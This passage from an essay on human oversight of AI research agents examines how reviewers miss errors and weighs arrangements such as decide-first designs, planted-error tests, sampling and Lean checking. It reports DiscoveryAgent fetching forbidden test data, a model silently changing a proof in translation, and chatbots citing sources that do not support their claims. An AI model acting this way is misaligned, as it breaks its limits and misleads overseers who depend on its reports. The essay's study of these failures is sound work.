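The survey by Ding and colleagues found that most research systems release their code but not their random seeds or logs, so outside reviewers seldom get even a badly organized record. A typical outside reviewer therefore has about the same information as the group with the paper and code. The survey also found that only 38% of the systems reported any method for checking that their results were new, so reviewers who doubt a claim of novelty often have to search the literature from the beginning.

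A complete record lets reviewers catch a report that misstates what the agent did, but it helps less when the report is accurate and the work itself was wrong. If the trial agent swapped the group labels when it loaded the data, its code, logs and summary would all be consistent with each other. To find the error, a reviewer would have to check whether the labels were right.

Two mistakes that DiscoveryAgent made on its own show that an audit can help with this too, if someone asks the right question. In one run, the agent downloaded the test data for its protein model against its instructions. An audit located the round in which this happened, and the researchers restarted the work from an earlier point. In another study, directed by a computational biologist, the agent had to identify paralogs, related genes that arose when one gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters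 of their names, so all genes starting with CD became one family. The letters CD mark molecules found on the surface of cells, many of which are unrelated to each other.

The AI system treated genes as a family because their names shared a prefix, a mistake that a person able to run the rest of the analysis would not make. The biologist chose or edited the hypothesis for each round, but the mistake was discovered only in an audit after the run, and it had compromised the conclusion of the round in which it occurred.

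### Reviewers who know the question from the inside

A reviewer who lacks the record may compensate by knowing the subject very well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies in which agents worked on questions that other researchers had already studied. Those researchers rejected both results.

Close knowledge of the question is a plausible explanation. Someone who has spent months on a problem knows which results would be surprising and which shortcuts give a good-looking answer for the wrong reason. They have also done much of the work independently, which is when a low correlation between their errors and the agent's is most useful.

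But two rejections are little evidence of how often reviewers catch bad results. A reviewer who catches half of bad results would reject two out of two a quarter of the time. The original researchers may also have been strict because they had their own answer in mind, or the results may have been so weak that any competent reader would have rejected them. To separate these explanations, the same people would have to judge some sound results, and outsiders would have to judge the same papers.

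Even if close knowledge explains the rejections, it would be hard to rely on. Few people have worked on the exact question an agent is investigating, and if they have answered it, there is less reason to run the agent. The scientist with the trial summary probably knows the disease and the drug, but has not analysed these patients.

### Why plausible errors go unchallenged

Reviewers may also see an error and accept it because everything around it looks right. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied how this happens with chatbots. Three academic researchers rated four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. The chatbots included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two others rated the same answers and then analysed what the first three had noticed and overlooked.

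The three evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. They seldom objected to irrelevant material and often seemed to regard it as a bonus. Gemini answered a question about bus passengers' rights in 1,551 words and Le Chat answered it in 386, but the longer answer did not contain better information. The evaluators had separate questions for correctness, relevance, depth and other qualities, but often confused these qualities. Oliveira and colleagues think the evaluators formed one overall impression and gave scores to match it.

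The last round used trick questions about things that do not exist. One was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the contradiction. When asked about an invented summit in Brussels, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources for them, but the sources covered related topics, not the summit.

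The study had only three evaluators, too few to provide a detection rate, and its chatbots are old. The evaluators didn't see the same error in both a short and a long answer, so the study can't establish that length caused them to miss it. Oliveira and colleagues cite an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which longer answers raised people's confidence even when they were less accurate. Together, the study and the experiment make it plausible that a polished report with many references gets less scrutiny than a bare one.

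### How invented references pass peer review

The best evidence that reviewers miss non-human errors in actual peer review comes from invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that most untraceable references in biology preprints remained in the versions that journals published. Any reviewer could have exposed one by searching for its title.

Reviewers miss invented references partly because they usually check whether a reference fits the sentence it supports and whether an important paper is missing. They rarely needed to check whether a cited paper exists when they reviewed human work. A language model writes an invented reference to fit the sentence, so it passes the check for fit at least as well as a real one.

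Reviewers also rely on the author. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that every publication system assumes the author has checked the work before reviewers do. When researchers produce more than they can read, that first check doesn't happen. If an author pastes in a reference without opening it, the reviewer is unknowingly the first person who could notice a mistake in it.

Time is another reason reviewers don't look up every reference. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent on average a little under two hours on a paper, according to figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. A biomedical paper has about 51 references. Searching for all of them at a minute each would take nearly half of that time, and in most papers the search would find nothing wrong.

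We can use the two audits described earlier to estimate how long a reviewer would have to search to find one invented reference. At the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated, about 1,400 per 10,000 biomedical papers, it would take about six hours. At the rate in the *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues, it would take about 165 hours. It is reasonable for an unpaid reviewer to skip this check and spend the time where it does more good, but as a result almost nobody does it.

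### When errors become rare

If AI systems make fewer mistakes, reviewers may become worse at finding those that remain. Psychologists have observed something similar in visual search, in which people look through many images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. People miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

Two changes in behaviour could produce this effect. People may become more reluctant to report a target because nearly all their earlier suspicions were wrong, and they may also stop looking sooner because they have rarely found anything. In signal detection terms, the reluctance to report is a higher criterion, while stopping sooner lowers sensitivity because the person has examined less of the image.

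The first change can be sensible. The formula for the best criterion, given in the discussion of over-trust, depends on how common errors are. Take a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5, for whom accepting a wrong summary is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one. If this reviewer always adjusts to the agent's error rate in the best way, the results for 1,000 summaries are these:

| Summaries that are wrong | Detection rate | Right summaries rejected | Wrong summaries accepted | Share of accepted summaries that are wrong |
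| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 (20%) | 91% | 356 | 17 | 3.8% |
| 50 (5%) | 63% | 113 | 19 | 2.2% |
| 10 (1%) | 22% | 11 | 8 | 0.8% |

When the agent's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, about as many wrong summaries get through review as before. The benefit is almost entirely that the reviewer rejects less sound work, so a laboratory that expected a fourfold improvement in safety would not get it. If reviewers also stop looking for errors sooner, they will do worse than the table suggests.

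Whether the effect carries over from images to scientific work is uncertain. Both tasks involve searching repeatedly for something that is usually absent. But people searching images know what the target looks like and decide within seconds, hundreds of times in a row. A scientist may review a few summaries a month, spend an hour on each, and not know what kind of error to expect. Each summary also contains many claims, so a scientist may find small mistakes often enough to stay alert even if serious ones are rare.

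A scientist can also follow a fixed procedure, such as opening the list of excluded patients every time. The result doesn't depend on whether the scientist expected a problem, although the temptation to skip the check probably grows each time a list turns out to be fine.

The planted-error experiments do not establish how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work because, like the experiments on wrong medical advice, they used far more errors than reviewers would normally meet. If the low-prevalence effect applies, meaning that people miss more errors when errors are rare, reviewers catch a smaller share in ordinary work than in these experiments. But reviewers also tend to stop after finding a few serious flaws, which would make the experiments underestimate the share they normally catch. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

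### Which figures are comparable

The table puts the measurements side by side.

| Study | Who reviewed | Errors to find | Found per reviewer | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | 203 journal reviewers | 10 major, planted | About 3 | About a third |
| *BMJ* trial | 418 to 522 reviewers per paper | 9 major, planted | 2.6 to 3.0 | 29% to 33% |
| Discrepancies in trial reports | 3 scientists | About 5 per report, not planted | 2.2 | At most 46% |
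| Queen and colleagues, paper and code | 4 researchers | 36, planted | 0.25 | 0.7% |
| Queen and colleagues, with record and audit tool | 4 researchers | 36, planted | 3.5 | 9.7% |
| Queen and colleagues, report only | An AI system | 25 false claims out of 50 | Does not apply | About 15% to 18% |
| Queen and colleagues, with record | An AI system | 25 false claims out of 50 | Does not apply | At least 93% |

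The two journal experiments can be compared with each other because both gave ordinary reviewers a medical manuscript with about ten major errors. Their results agree closely. The two results for the AI system can also be compared with each other, and so can the two groups of four researchers, though those groups are small.

Comparisons across these pairs are much weaker. Journal reviewers work from the text, so the errors they found had to be recognizable there, while many of the errors in the agent's paper could be confirmed only against the code or the logs. The reviewers of the agent's paper also had about half as much time. The difference between 33% and 0.7% therefore doesn't show that people are nearly fifty times worse at reviewing AI-written papers.

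The share of errors found also depends on how many there are to find. A reviewer who can examine and write up only a handful of problems in an hour will find a small share of 36 errors, however good they are, so the number found per reviewer is a fairer measure. By that measure, the researchers with the audit tool did about as well as the *BMJ* reviewers, in less time and with the easy errors excluded. The researchers without the tool found about a tenth as many as the *BMJ* reviewers.

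Nobody has measured how often a person notices an error that an agent made on its own, such as the invented gene families or a pair of swapped labels, in a report that is otherwise correct. Those rates would matter most for the drug trial. In every experiment with planted errors, someone chose the errors in advance, and those in the agent's paper were misstatements of results that the record contradicted. To measure how often people notice an agent's own errors, researchers would need a set of real agent reports whose errors they had already found by a more reliable method than reading.

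## Arrangements meant to make human review work better

A laboratory can change what its reviewers see, when they see it, or which outputs they check. Four of the seven arrangements discussed here are meant mainly to support premise 4, that the scientist judges an output instead of deferring to it. The others measure the reviewer's performance, make better use of limited time, or replace some of the reading with a more reliable check.

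### Recording a judgement first

The scientist could look at the trial data, write down whether the drug seems to work, and only then open the agent's summary. This avoids anchoring and keeps the scientist's errors more independent of the agent's (premise 2).

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-ray images with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. This looks more like a greater readiness to reject the tool's answers than a better ability to recognize its errors. When these radiologists disagreed with the tool, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion.

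*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one in which they decided first. Among the 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a laboratory that requires such a design should expect its scientists to look for ways around it.

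The radiologists who answered first took no longer than the others, but a scientist who repeated the whole trial analysis might need days. The scientist could instead write down only which patients should count and which statistical test to use, which takes a few minutes. That would expose a strange exclusion rule, but it would miss swapped group labels, because the agent's choice of patients and test would still match what the scientist had written.

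### Explanations and confidence scores

An AI system can also give reasons for its answer, or a confidence score. These are meant to help reviewers notice bad reasons and look harder at uncertain answers.

To tell whether such an arrangement works, we need to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) propose measuring how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Appropriate reliance requires both rates to be high.

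The invented figures below show how average accuracy can hide a problem. They cover 40 cases in which either the scientist or the agent was right at first, but not both.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist wrong, agent right (30 cases): scientist switches | 15 (50%) | 21 (70%) |
| Scientist right, agent wrong (10 cases): scientist keeps own answer | 7 (70%) | 5 (50%) |
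| Right final decisions | 22 | 26 |

The explanation improves the total, but the scientist now gives in to five of the agent's errors instead of three.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) showing that explanations can lead people to trust predictions when they shouldn't. Later studies confirmed this and suggested remedies, such as making explanations easier to check or including sources. Ding and colleagues likewise conclude that explanations do not automatically lead people to rely on AI more appropriately.

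One reason is that an explanation often contains no new evidence. If the trial agent swapped the group labels, it can still explain at length why the supposedly treated patients did better. Access to the work itself (premise 3) is more useful. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Wang (2026) in which people guided a coding agent but saw only the output of its code. The agent never completed a full task, because many different faults in the code could produce the same output. Letting people see the code solved the problem.

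Confidence scores have a different weakness. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that it is right in 90% of the cases it marks as 90% certain. Suppose the agent gives 100 summaries this score and 90 are right. If 20 of the summaries cover trials with many dropouts and 8 of those are wrong, the agent was right in only 60% of them. The score is accurate on average but badly misleading for a scientist whose trial had many dropouts. Ding and colleagues make a similar point about scientific prediction models, whose confidence scores do not indicate when a case lies outside the conditions under which they were calibrated.

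Explanations and scores cost little to produce. Their main cost is the extra errors that get through if they make reviewers more trusting.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Reviewers could also learn which tasks a model tends to get wrong. This would make their distrust more selective. It would also help with premise 5, because they could spend their limited time where errors are likely.

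Stringham and colleagues wanted to know why an earlier attempt at this had failed. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) had automatically found patterns in a language model's mistakes and taught them to users, but the users' answers to exam questions with the model's help did not become more accurate. Stringham and colleagues first asked whether there were any patterns worth teaching. They used two measures:

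coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern.

Suppose the trial agent has made 40 errors in past analyses, 12 of them in the 30 trials with many dropouts. The coverage of "many dropouts" is 12/40, or 30%. Its error ratio is 12 errors to 18 correct analyses, or 0.67. Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong in at least one case in three.

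Such patterns did exist. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. This is a warning for anyone who hopes to teach the weaknesses of a better model, because someone who learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors. (Other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns.)

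The teaching study, from December 2025, had 20 participants, all doctoral students in language processing or their friends. They read 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use the model for each one. After a lesson on the model's strengths and weaknesses, they answered again for the same 20 questions. Eighteen participants got better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average effect size was d = 0.88 (0.8 is conventionally considered large).

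The gains varied by subject. Participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied the lessons to questions they didn't fit. The study also had no group that answered twice without a lesson, so part of the gains may come from seeing the questions a second time.

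These results are compatible with the earlier failure, because people who know that a model is bad at a question may still be unable to answer it themselves, so their final answers don't improve. That inability matters less in scientific review, where a scientist who distrusts the agent's exclusions can send the summary back or ask a statistician.

The study cost $390, and each session took up to 75 minutes. Finding the patterns is harder because it requires many past outputs with known errors. The automatic method that Mozannar and colleagues used never scored above 3.25 out of 5 for how well its descriptions matched known patterns. A simpler method, asking a language model to describe what the failed questions had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5. A laboratory would also have to repeat the work whenever its agent changed.

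### Narrowing the choices

All the arrangements described so far leave the reviewer to decide when to trust the AI. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) presents a system meant to remove that decision. The system offers the person several options instead of one recommendation, so the person has no single answer to defer to.

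An AI agent first scores every possible action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0. Apart from a small random adjustment, the person may choose any action a whose score q(a) satisfies

q(a) ≥ 1 − ε.

Only the agent's favourite remains when ε = 0, and the person can choose anything when ε = 1. The random adjustment makes the results change smoothly as ε changes, so a search procedure can find the best value with fewer trials.

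Straitouri and colleagues tested this on 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles, and at each step the player chose one burning tile to extinguish. On their own, people did much worse than the AI agent. With ε at its best setting, about 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people on their own and 2.31% better than the agent. The gain over the agent is small but important, because it means the players contributed something the agent lacked.

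A drug trial is very different from this game. Suppose the agent considers four rules for excluding patients and gives them scores of 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the scientist can choose only between the first two. If the rule that keeps every patient scored 0.6, the scientist cannot consider it. Narrowing the choices works when the agent's scores are roughly right, but they may be badly wrong when the agent makes an error that a person would not.

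A laboratory could add "none of these" to the list, but the scientist would once again have to judge when to distrust the agent. Without that option, the arrangement weakens premise 5, because the scientist has no authority to choose anything outside the list. The arrangement also requires a task with separate options, and finding the best ε requires many rounds with known outcomes. The wildfire study cost £5,280, and the same number of rounds with real scientific decisions would cost far more.

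### Planted errors as a test of the reviewer

In the journal experiments described earlier, researchers planted errors to study peer review. A laboratory could routinely do the same to find out whether its own reviewers catch errors. This would test whether premises 2 to 5 jointly hold in that laboratory, though it wouldn't repair any one premise. Green wants roughly this evidence from institutions before they rely on human oversight.

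Suppose a colleague inserts 40 errors into a batch of agent reports and the reviewer finds 12. The reviewer's detection rate is 12/40, or 30%. If the reviewer also reported 15 real errors, and real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, those 15 are about 30% of all the real errors. The batch then contains about

15 / 0.30 = 50

real errors, of which 35 are still there.

The estimate is rough. With only 40 planted errors, a reviewer who found 12 might have a true detection rate from about 18% to 45%, which would put the number of real errors between about 33 and 83. The assumption that real and planted errors are equally hard to find matters even more. If real errors are only half as easy to find, there are about 100 of them.

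Errors planted to test a reviewer have to resemble the ones the AI agent makes. To plant swapped labels properly, for example, someone would have to swap them in the data and rerun the whole analysis so that the code, figures and text all agree. This is slow, but changing one number in the summary would test only whether the reviewer notices a contradiction. The test should also count how many sound claims the reviewer rejects.

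Planting errors may also keep reviewers more alert, because they know that errors are coming. This could offset the tendency to miss errors when they are rare. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage partly for this reason. The danger is that a planted error stays in a report and someone acts on it, so the laboratory has to list every change and undo them all before anyone uses the report.

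### Checking a sample thoroughly

When reviewers have too many outputs to read (premise 5), a laboratory can pick some at random and check those completely, for example by repeating the analysis from the raw data. If a share e of outputs is wrong, the chance of meeting at least one error in n fully checked outputs is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 5%, the chance reaches 95% at n = 59. Rarer errors need much larger samples.

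| Share of outputs that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of meeting an error |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are correct only if a full check always reveals an error. If the reviewer notices only 30% of errors, the laboratory needs 199 checks instead of 59.

Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 claims, as in the earlier example, would take 167 hours. Spending two hours on each claim in a sample of 59 would take 118. If all 59 are correct, the laboratory can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the claims are wrong, which it could not establish by skimming all 1,000. But the other 941 go unchecked, and up to about 50 of them could still be wrong. Sampling is therefore a good way to decide whether an agent is reliable enough to use, but it can't replace checking the one summary used to decide whether patients receive a drug.

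The sample also has to be random. Pal and Mueller's dashboard for the papers by FARS uses automated review scores, novelty and recurring weaknesses to direct readers to particular papers. They suggest spending more effort on borderline papers. This is sensible for finding known kinds of problem, such as weak comparisons with earlier methods, which were more common in the low-scoring papers. But a paper with an error that the automated reviewer can't recognize may get a high score and never reach a person. A laboratory could use the dashboard to choose most of the papers it reads and still check a few at random.

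### Independent checks in place of reading

The last arrangement is to use a test that doesn't depend on the agent, because reading is a weak way to find errors. Ding and colleagues rank such checks in eight tiers, by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and how easily a system could pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Proof checker | Mathematics |
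| 2 | Running the code against tests | Programming |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulation | Robotic laboratories, physics |
| 4 | Comparing claims with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| 5 | Scores from a trained model or other stand-in for the goal | Automated research loops |
| 6 | A human expert's judgement | Work with AI assistants |
| 7 | Agreement among AI agents, or their logs | Teams of agents |
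| 8 | The model's own opinion | AI systems that grade output |

Human judgement ranks sixth because an expert, unlike a proof checker, can be persuaded to accept a wrong answer. The ranking is based on these criteria, not on counts of the errors each check misses. Some placements are debatable, since a good statistician would probably judge the drug trial better than a trained scoring model, which ranks one tier higher.

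Ding and colleagues also point out that the tiers apply to single claims, not whole systems. In the drug trial, rerunning the code can confirm the arithmetic, and searching for each reference can confirm that it exists. A blood test can show whether patients in the treatment group took the drug, which would expose swapped labels. None of these checks can show whether it was right to exclude the patients with side effects. The risk is that a reader who sees that the code ran and the references are real will trust the conclusion too.

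### What a proof checker leaves to people

Even at the top of the ranking, people still have work to do. Lean, a programming language widely used to check proofs, requires every step to follow from earlier ones. But someone has to translate the mathematical claim into Lean first, and Lean can't check whether the translation means the same thing as the original claim.

The conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2 is unproved. An AI system could write it in Lean as "for every n there are primes p and q above n that differ by at most 2". That version allows p and q to be the same prime, so it means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. Lean would accept a correct proof of this version, and a reader who saw only that the proof had passed would think the conjecture was solved.

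The translated proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors without noting the change. Lean accepted the translated proof, which was valid, but this was no evidence that the written proof was valid.

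Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between paper and code in a much larger case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper with Lean code. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the code needs five, which makes it weaker. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who want to build on the paper's intermediate steps still have to check them by hand.

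Formal checking takes relatively little machine time. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 formalizing and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

### The load of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

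If each family has one main result, about 216 are left for people to check. At 20 hours each, an illustrative figure, this would take about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work by specialists in the right fields. Checking all 372 by hand would take about 7,400 hours, so the Lean proofs save a lot of work, but not enough to make the rest manageable.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI's own audit found the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts. A faithful translation into Lean would have exposed this kind of error before publication. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or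 fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

Reviewers need time even to decide which of OpenAI's manuscripts to read. The guide to the abstracts is about 40 pages long, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That would have let reviewers start with questions only they can answer, such as whether the Lean statement matches the claim and whether the result is new.

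A result's novelty can be in doubt even when its proof passes, because Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not who had the idea first. In August, OpenAI published ten results, all with complete Lean proofs (Quartz, 2026). Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

OpenAI took a more cautious approach later in October, when it said its model had proved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics. According to Hindustan Times, it gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. This spares other researchers from reading a proof that may be wrong, but nobody else can look for errors until the committee finishes.
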